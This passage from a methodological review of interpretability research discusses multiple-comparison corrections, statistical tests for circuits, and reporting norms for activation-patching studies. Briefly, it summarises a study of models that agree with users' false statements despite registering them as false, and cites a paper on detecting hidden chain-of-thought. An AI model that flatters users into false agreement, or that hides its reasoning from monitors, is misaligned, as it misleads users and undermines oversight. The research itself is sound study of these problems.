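At the two highest strengths, the effects ranged from 17 to 33 points and all adjusted p-values were below 0.001. Jung and colleagues corrected for testing two directions at each strength but not for testing six strengths. Correcting for all 12 comparisons would not have changed these results.

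The third strength also shows how an early estimate can shrink. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 12.31 points, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05. The later sample of 100 included the pilot's 30 random seeds, but the estimate was less than half as large. If the reused seeds had the same average effect as before, the 70 new ones would have averaged about 3 points. But at the fifth strength, the estimate rose from 12.84 points in the pilot to 17.13 in the later sample.

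A correction for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible when p-values are computed from too few resamples. In a separate analysis in the same paper, Jung and colleagues compared their probes with predictions from the text alone in a family of 1,300 tests, and computed each p-value from 10,000 resamples. The smallest possible p-value was 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, but Holm's method required the smallest one to be at most 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004. No result could have been significant, however large the effect. Jung and colleagues point this out and do not treat the lack of significance as evidence that the probes had no advantage. A significant result would have required at least 25,999 resamples.

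*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines whether the same attention heads register a false statement and govern whether a model agrees with a user who makes it. Pandey applied three interventions to six models (mean ablation of the shared heads, removal of a "sycophancy" direction from the residual stream, and activation patching). A Benjamini–Hochberg correction made no difference, with 14 of the 18 results still significant.

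The other four were far from significant before correction. In two of them, the model agreed with the user on every prompt, so its agreement rate had no room to rise. In a third, the model agreed on only 3.5% of prompts. The fourth was a rise of 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to +17. These results reflect ceiling effects, a floor effect and imprecise measurement, which correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix.

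Readers can also use the adjusted values to work out which results would have passed a stricter correction. Holm's method would have kept 12 of the 18, dropping the activation patching results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The claim that the interventions work in most of the models would still hold, but Qwen3-8B would have no significant results left, because patching was the only one of the three interventions with a significant result for that model.

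When correcting for multiple comparisons, *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support, "not by convenience". It corrects its 16 main results as one family and 24 robustness checks on one of those claims as another. The paper adds that losing significance after correction is not evidence of a zero effect. Splitting a large scan into small families, such as one for each layer, would weaken the correction without changing the claim the researcher makes from the whole scan.

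### Three tests for a circuit

Shi and colleagues faced the same question for whole circuits, where one claim can involve hundreds of edges. They proposed three strict tests.

The **equivalence** test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher on a prompt. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores 0.001 logits lower on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 logits higher on half of the prompts and 5 lower on the rest passes.

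The independence test checks whether the rest of the model still carries information about the task after the researcher removes the circuit. The null hypothesis is that the remaining model's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score. The test uses permutation to check for any relationship between the two scores, including nonlinear ones.

The minimality test, described earlier, checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. Its null hypothesis is that an edge matters more than 90% of the randomly added edges do. Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction across the tested edges, and a circuit fails if any edge is unnecessary after correction.

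They tested six circuits, two of them in compiled Tracr models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The table contains nine failures. If every null hypothesis were true, 18 tests at a 5% error rate would produce about one, so the number of tests does not explain all nine failures.

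In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, which reverses the usual effect of a correction. In a circuit with 100 edges, the correction lowers the threshold for calling an edge unnecessary from 0.05 to 0.0005, so the circuit passes more easily. A small sample of prompts likewise makes the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence against a circuit than passing is evidence for it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

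When edges were removed cumulatively from the circuits that failed the minimality test, starting with the least important, the greater-than circuit kept the same faithfulness without about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit without about a fifth. This is more informative than a pass or fail because it shows how much of each circuit is unnecessary and checks that the edges are redundant together, not just individually. The circuit for Python documentation passed the test, but it also had a few edges that made no difference to faithfulness. The random edges used for comparison had almost no effect, so even an edge with a tiny effect looked necessary.

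### The case against routine correction

Many patching scans are exploratory. A researcher uses the heat map to decide what to study next, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. A strict correction could hide a head with a weak but real effect that further experiments would have confirmed. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Asiaee also says that Bonferroni wastes the most information in scans of individual components.

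This is a good argument for leaving the scan uncorrected, but it does not extend to the paper's conclusions. Once the brightest cell in a heat map is used as evidence that a particular head performs the task, the heat map is no longer exploratory, and that claim requires either a corrected p-value or a new measurement of the head.

New data are also far easier to collect from neural networks than from brain imaging. Measuring the selected heads on new prompts is usually better than correcting the original results for multiple comparisons, because it addresses both false positives and inflated effects. It replaces the correction only if the researcher settles the list of heads beforehand and reports any that fail to replicate.

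Correcting for multiple comparisons is practical when data are easy to generate. In the earlier power calculation, detecting a mean effect of 0.20 logits took 126 prompts for a single planned test. It takes 313 with a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, and about 510 with one for all 32,491 edges. The threshold in standard errors rises very slowly with the number of tests, so a much larger scan needs only moderately more prompts per component.

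Correction is irrelevant for very large effects. Head 9.9 adds an average of 2.58 logits to a corrupted IOI run over 1,000 prompt pairs, and no reasonable correction would cast doubt on that. But studies often make claims about the full list of important heads, such as how many there are or which layers contain them. Those claims depend on the heads with marginal effects, where correction matters most.

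A more fundamental objection to correction is that few components in a connected network have an effect of exactly zero, so the false positives it prevents are rare. Researchers can answer this objection by testing whether each effect exceeds the smallest one that matters. However, testing which of 144 heads exceed 0.10 logits, for example, still creates 144 chances of error, so it requires a correction or a second measurement.

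### Comparisons that readers do not see

The number of cells in a heat map understates the number of comparisons if the researcher tried several versions of the analysis. Suppose a researcher scans 144 heads with three metrics, two kinds of corruption and three sets of token positions. That makes 18 heat maps and 2,592 comparisons, with about 130 false positives expected at the 5% level if no head has a real effect. A reader who sees only the clearest heat map would correct for 144 comparisons instead of 2,592.

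*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience case in which research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and reached different results. Each group's choices may have been reasonable, which makes the problem hard to notice within a single study.

The permutation test can include the alternatives a researcher remembers trying. In each shuffle, the researcher records the largest standardized effect over all the heads and all 18 versions of the scan. Because the versions are strongly correlated, this threshold will usually be well below the Bonferroni threshold for 2,592 tests.

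Readers can sometimes detect the problem from the p-values. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting each of its effects at the 5% level, only about a quarter of its significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05. If most of them do, the study was probably too small or its results were selected from a larger set of attempts.

Jung and colleagues disclose that they piloted steering on OLMo and a Gemma model, then ran the main experiment on OLMo alone. No steering strength moved the Gemma model's stories in both intended directions, and at the two highest strengths every steered story was degenerate and contained no events that the researchers could score. Without the Gemma results, readers might have assumed that a direction that predicts social events can generally be used to control them.

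Testing on new prompts corrects for picking a head that scored well by chance, but not for picking a method because it gives a striking result. For example, the peak in factual recall was much higher with noise than with a swapped subject. A researcher who tried both and kept the noise would find the same high peak on every new set of prompts, because the difference comes from the intervention, not sampling error. Readers would need the results from the discarded method to see how much the peak depends on that choice.

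## What an intervention study should report

A reader who sees "head 9.9 recovers 60%" cannot tell which metric or replacement activation produced the figure, how many heads the researchers tried, or what a random head would have scored. Several critiques describe what authors should report to answer these questions.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour of a network. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

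### What published papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how often papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal claim. For activation patching they list three:

- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate dormant or parallel pathways.
- The metric reflects the behaviour that the claim is about.

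One coder read ten well-known interpretability papers, including the original IOI study. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, and none ran a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score separate from the causal claim.

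Two coders then rated 30 papers from their abstracts and publication details. They again found no dedicated section, but this is weak evidence because an abstract would rarely show whether the main text has one. The number of papers that used a score in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Patching papers made this substitution less often than others. Under the stricter rule, two of seven did, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into interpretable features. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed their assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

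The ten-paper audit is more informative because it drew on the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, so it cannot show how common the problem is across the field. They also did not count how many papers report confidence intervals, controls or corrections for multiple comparisons. Others offer informed judgments without counts. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit studies seldom report uncertainty, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's persistent problems.

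### What the critiques recommend

| | Main items to report | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | Effects on the logit difference, using matched prompts | One default |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | Several metrics, and the prompts the claim covers | Matched prompts, several metrics |
| Miller and colleagues | The exact ablation procedure, the task the circuit should perform, and average and worst cases | Whichever fits the task |
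| Méloux and colleagues | How much circuits vary across resampled prompts, and the reasons for each setting | Several settings and strengths of intervention |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Uncertainty, comparison with a null, rival explanations and the scope of the claim | Whichever fits the question |
| Asiaee | The population of prompts and interventions, the score, and a confidence sequence | A small family of interventions |
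| Lin and Liu | Identification assumptions, and what would count against each | Any |
| Barez and colleagues | Necessity, sufficiency, interchange and specificity, with random controls | Several tests |
| Lan and colleagues | Code, prompts and seeds, clean and corrupted baselines, and sensitivity analyses | Several metrics and corruptions |

The critiques agree most on the need to describe the experiment. Miller and colleagues ask studies to state their procedure precisely, and to test edges when the circuit is defined by them. They also want studies to report worst cases as well as averages, because the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points.

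Asiaee's checklist begins with the same description, stated as a population of prompts, a population of interventions and a score. Researchers should then report a confidence sequence instead of a single estimate. If they steer their sampling toward failures, they should also report how much of the sampling they steered and confirm that they reweighted the results. If they scan many components, they should either correct the intervals or label them as optimistic.

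*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that authors should report how poorly even their best explanation fits and whether other explanations fit equally well. If several do, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It presents this workflow in formal notation, which it treats as optional, but its recommendations on nulls, uncertainty and scope are meant literally.

Lin and Liu's protocol has five requirements. Authors should say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and, if it is, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should have a numbered list of assumptions with the evidence for each. For each core assumption, they should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of a finding that would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

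Lin and Liu apply this to the IOI circuit. "Interpretability in the Wild" would have had to state its assumption that the circuit covers every pathway for the task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues later found missing heads, which give good reason to doubt that assumption. Stating it would have shown other researchers what to test, though it would not have prevented the problem.

### Four tests for a causal claim

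Barez and colleagues propose the most detailed set of measurements. For a set of components *S* and a behaviour *B*, they recommend four tests:

1. **Necessity.** Ablate *S* and calculate 1 − (score with *S* ablated) / (score of the full model).
2. **Sufficiency.** Ablate everything outside *S* and calculate (score with only *S* intact) / (score of the full model).
3. **Interchange.** Swap the activations of *S* between inputs that call for different behaviours, and check whether the output follows the swap.
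4. **Specificity.** Divide the size of the effect on *B* by the total size of the effects on *B* and a set of control behaviours.

Comparing the necessity and sufficiency results with those for random sets of the same size is a useful minimum, but Xu's experiments showed that the random sets should match the tested set's layers as well as its size.

The necessity formula can give odd results when components oppose each other. It amounts to dividing the drop in the score by the full model's score, which is about 3.6 logits for GPT-2 small on IOI. With the drops Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, necessity is 4.75 / 3.6 = 1.32 for the 26-head circuit and 3.68 / 3.6 = 1.02 for all 144 heads. By this measure, the circuit is more necessary than the full set of heads that contains it, so a study should report the raw scores next to the ratio.

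A specificity score depends on how many control tasks a study includes. The five heads in Huang's study lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on copying and 0.273 on addition, so their specificity for copying is 0.412 / (0.412 + 0.273), or 0.60. If eight more control tasks had each shown the same drop as addition, the score would have been 0.14, even though the effect on copying would have been the same. A study that reports a specificity score should therefore also report the number of control tasks and the effect on each.

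Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring coverage, the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds a stated minimum. Coverage is easy to calculate from stored results and shows whether an average describes most prompts or only a few.

### One default method or several

Zhang and Nanda recommend one default for patching studies, while Miller and colleagues would let the choice of ablation depend on the task. Méloux and colleagues recommend deliberately varying the intervention. When they added noise of different amplitudes to GPT-2 small's token vectors, the circuits they found changed with the amplitude, which a study using only one amplitude could not have detected. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

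These recommendations are compatible in practice. A shared default lets readers compare studies, and a second intervention shows how much the result depends on that default. If the claim requires a different intervention, such as zero ablation to find out why the model produces a name at all, authors can explain the choice and report the default as the second intervention.

### A threshold for stability

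Méloux and colleagues propose the most specific threshold. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between circuits from at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. A circuit that falls short would need a caveat about its structure but need not be rejected.

The threshold is hard to meet. Of the eight combinations of model and task with resampling results above, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets it, and that circuit has a single edge.

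A threshold of 0.8 on the overlap index is hard to apply fairly to circuits of different sizes. Two circuits with 20 edges each must share at least 18 to exceed it, so two or three borderline edges can decide the outcome. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally and that a weighted version might reveal a stable core. Reporting the index, the circuit sizes and how often each edge recurs is more informative than reporting only whether the circuit passed.

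### Tests, intervals and assumptions

Asiaee relies on intervals, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more weight on tests against a null. An interval shows how precisely a study has measured an effect, while a test against a null shows whether other components, directions or networks would have produced an effect as large. Kadir and Sonntag's study of visual heads needed both, because the narrow interval for one comparison did not account for the much larger variation between random sets.

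Neither method can establish that an effect occurred through the proposed mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges this, and Lin and Liu make it their main point.

The requirement to name a finding that would count against the claim seems more important than the requirement for a numbered section. An assumption such as "patching does not activate parallel pathways" is easy to write and to copy from one paper to the next, whereas a specific prediction is harder to copy and readers can check it.

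### A short list of norms

The following list is a synthesis that no single critique proposes in full. Its first part is the minimum that an exploratory scan should report. Every item in that part can be computed from the scan's existing results, so reporting them requires no extra runs of the network.

| Report for any scan | Failure it guards against | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, components, positions, replacement activation, direction, metric and order of averaging | Studies report the same percentage for different quantities | Miller and colleagues; Asiaee |
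| The raw effect and the clean–corrupted gap next to any percentage, and the log probability of each answer | Small gaps inflate ratios, and general damage looks like recovery | Heimersheim and Nanda; Kulumba and colleagues |
| Effects and standard errors for every component scanned, and the number of versions tried | Readers mistake the best of many results for a planned one | Asiaee; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |

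A study that claims a named component or circuit performs a step needs to report more. The compute figures below count forward passes (runs of the network) per prompt pair, for one component in a model small enough to patch directly.

| Also report for a confirmatory claim | Failure it guards against | Source | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect on new prompts from new templates, with an interval calculated across templates | Selection inflates effects, and shared wording makes intervals too narrow | Huang; Asiaee | 3 |
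| The smallest effect that would matter, set in advance | Trivial effects become significant in large samples | Kadu and colleagues | 0 |
| Both directions of patching, and a second corrupted prompt | The conclusion depends on one experimental choice | Vaidyanathan and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues | 4 |
| At least 20 control interventions, matched by layer | Almost any component would have the same effect | Barez and colleagues; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Xu | 20 or more |
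| The effect on another task | The intervention damages the model in general | Barez and colleagues | 2 per prompt in the other task |
| The main assumption, and a result that would count against it | A sound measurement supports the wrong explanation | Lin and Liu | 0 if existing runs can test it |

A study that makes claims about circuits should also report the stability results that Méloux and colleagues recommend. If the search for a circuit scores every edge on each prompt separately and then averages the scores, researchers can resample the stored scores without running the network again. If each step depends on the one before, as when a method removes edges in sequence, they have to repeat the whole search for every resample.

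The rank test needs at least 20 controls to give a p-value below 0.05, so a study that tests several claims needs more.

### The same result written in two ways

Suppose a study patches every head of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. All the numbers in this example are invented. The study might report its main result like this:

> Activation patching shows that head 9.9 recovers 60% of IOI performance, so it is the main head that copies the correct name to the output.

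The table gives the same result with the items on the list filled in.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Scan | All 144 heads, patched one at a time at the last token; 150 prompts from the 15 original templates; one metric and one type of corruption tried |
| Intervention | Clean activation patched into a run about three unrelated people |
| Score | Logit of the correct name minus logit of the subject's name, averaged over prompts before dividing; no prompts dropped or clipped |
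| Scan result | Gain of 2.04 logits out of a gap of 3.40 (60%), the largest of the 144 heads |
| Result on new prompts | Gain of 1.80 logits (95% interval 1.58 to 2.02) out of a gap of 3.40 (53%); 300 prompts from 30 new templates |
| Smallest effect that matters | 0.34 logits, a tenth of the gap in the scan; the gain was larger than this on 92% of prompts |
| Each answer separately | Log probability of the correct name rose by 1.90, and that of the subject's name rose by 0.10 |
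| Other direction | Corrupting the head in the clean run lowered the score by 0.30 logits (0.15 to 0.45) |
| Second corrupted prompt | With the second subject name swapped, a gain of 1.40 logits out of a gap of 6.90 (20%); in the other direction, a loss of 1.30 |
| Control heads | The largest gain among the 35 other heads in layers 8 to 10 was 0.90 logits (*p* = 1/36 = 0.028) |
| Control activation | The head's activation from an IOI prompt with other names changed the score by 0.02 logits (−0.05 to 0.09) |
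| Another task | Replacing the head's output with its output on another prompt lowered the log probability of a correct year in the greater-than task by 0.01 |
| Main assumption | The head copies the name it attends to; equal attention to both names in clean runs would count against this, but it gave 60% to the correct name and 5% to the subject |

The fuller version lowers the best estimate from 60% to 53%. A difference of this size could easily be sampling error, but 53% is the better figure to quote because it comes from prompts the researchers did not use to choose the head.

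The choice of corrupted prompt matters much more. Swapping one name lowers the recovery from 53% to 20%, although the raw gain falls only from 1.80 to 1.40 logits. Most of the change in the percentage comes from the gap, which doubles because the model now gives the other name a higher logit, and reporting only "60%" would have hidden this.

The word "main" also has to go. When the rest of the model is intact, losing the head costs only 0.30 logits with the first corrupted prompt. The interval for that loss contains the 0.34-logit margin, so the study cannot say whether the loss is large enough to matter. A sentence that matches the evidence would be:

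Restoring head 9.9 in a run about unrelated people adds about 1.8 logits, more than restoring any other head in layers 8 to 10, but removing it from the intact model subtracts only about 0.3.

The control heads come from three layers because layer 9 has only 11 other heads, too few for the rank test to reach 0.05.

The scan takes 146 runs for each of its 150 prompts, or 21,900 in total. The confirmatory part costs less than this:

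| Part of the study | Runs |
|---|---|
| New prompts: clean, corrupted and patched | 900 |
| Other direction and second corrupted prompt | 1,200 |
| 35 control heads | 10,500 |
| Control activation | 300 |
| Another task | 600 |
| **Total** | **13,500** |

The full version therefore takes about 62% more runs than the scan alone, and the control heads account for more than three quarters of the increase. Using 20 control heads instead of 35 would save 4,500 runs, but one control head with a larger effect would then raise the p-value to 0.095.

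### Cost on large models

Barez and colleagues concede that their full framework may require too much compute for large models. The amount depends mostly on how many components a study tests. Measuring the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs, and larger models have far more edges.

A confirmatory test of one component takes much less compute. With 100 prompts, 20 controls and 100 prompts from another task, the items in the second table take 29 runs per prompt, or 2,900 in total. Each run processes one short prompt and generates no text. Researchers with enough compute to scan a large model can usually run this test too.

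A gradient approximation such as edge attribution patching can replace exact patching in the scan. Barez and colleagues recommend checking the approximate scores against measured intervention effects, using correlation and average error. Checking a few dozen components, including some with low scores, would show whether the approximation is good enough for the model and task. Checking only the highest-scoring components would miss important ones that the approximation scored too low.

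*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that several nulls take at most one run each. Examples include shuffling the labels, randomly rotating the residual stream, and giving one part of the model new random weights. None of these requires training a new network.

### Ritual compliance

Authors can satisfy a checklist without improving their experiments. Lan and colleagues warn that passing one can create a "false sense of rigor", and say that guidelines should be only one part of an evaluation. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from standard phrases.

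Lan and colleagues' own example shows why the contents of the list matter. They imagine an audit of a study that locates the parts of a medical model responsible for recognizing heart attacks. The prompts, corruptions and baselines are sound, and the auditors reproduce the main results. But the study measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors measure logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, and the central claim fails.

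None of the ten steps in the general procedure that accompanies this example explicitly requires random control components, confidence intervals or a correction for the number of components scanned, though the paper does recommend null baselines in a separate table. A study could follow all ten steps and still report a head that ranked first out of 144 by chance.

Reporting requirements are harder to satisfy by rote when they ask for numbers that could turn out badly. Authors can write "we considered alternative explanations" whatever they found, but they cannot report the largest effect among 35 control heads without measuring it. Most of the items listed above require this kind of measurement. The exception is the statement of assumptions, which should therefore name a specific result.

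Lin and Liu's protocol has another loophole, because it applies only to papers that use causal language. Authors could avoid it by writing that a head "is important for" a task, which most readers would still take as a causal claim. In eight of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited, the abstract made its causal claim only implicitly. The standard would be more effective if it applied to any paper that draws conclusions about a mechanism from an intervention, whatever words the paper uses.

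### Arbitrary thresholds and premature standards

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. The same is true of the 0.8 threshold for circuit stability, the two standard deviations that Zhang and Nanda use to flag heads, and the conventional 0.05 for p-values. This is a good reason to publish the underlying values, so that readers can apply other thresholds, but a weaker reason to avoid thresholds altogether. A researcher who sets a threshold in advance cannot move it after seeing the results.

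Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should cover only the minimum an experiment needs and should change as evidence accumulates. They are replying to researchers who worry that standards would restrict a young field. Their example is MIAME, a biology standard that specifies the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment (a measurement of the activity of many genes at once). MIAME doesn't restrict which hypotheses scientists may study.

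Separating exploratory from confirmatory work addresses much of this concern. A researcher looking for ideas can try any intervention and has to report only what they did. The stricter items apply when the researcher presents the result as evidence of how the network works.

### Better methods or better statistics

A more serious objection is that interpretability needs better methods more than better statistics. Good evidence supports part of this objection, since no confidence interval would have revealed the spoofing that Li and Janson measured or the faulty hook that Huang found.

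*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many improvements in method are themselves statistical, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be. Researchers also need statistics to tell whether a new method is better, as in Asiaee's comparison of two compressed networks.

Lan and colleagues argue that even if an intervention is justified only by working in practice, researchers must define what "works" means and test it on realistic cases. A practical benchmark also needs a baseline, just as much as a claim about mechanisms does. With MedGemma's pneumonia vector, for example, choosing a better threshold for a positive answer worked just as well as steering.
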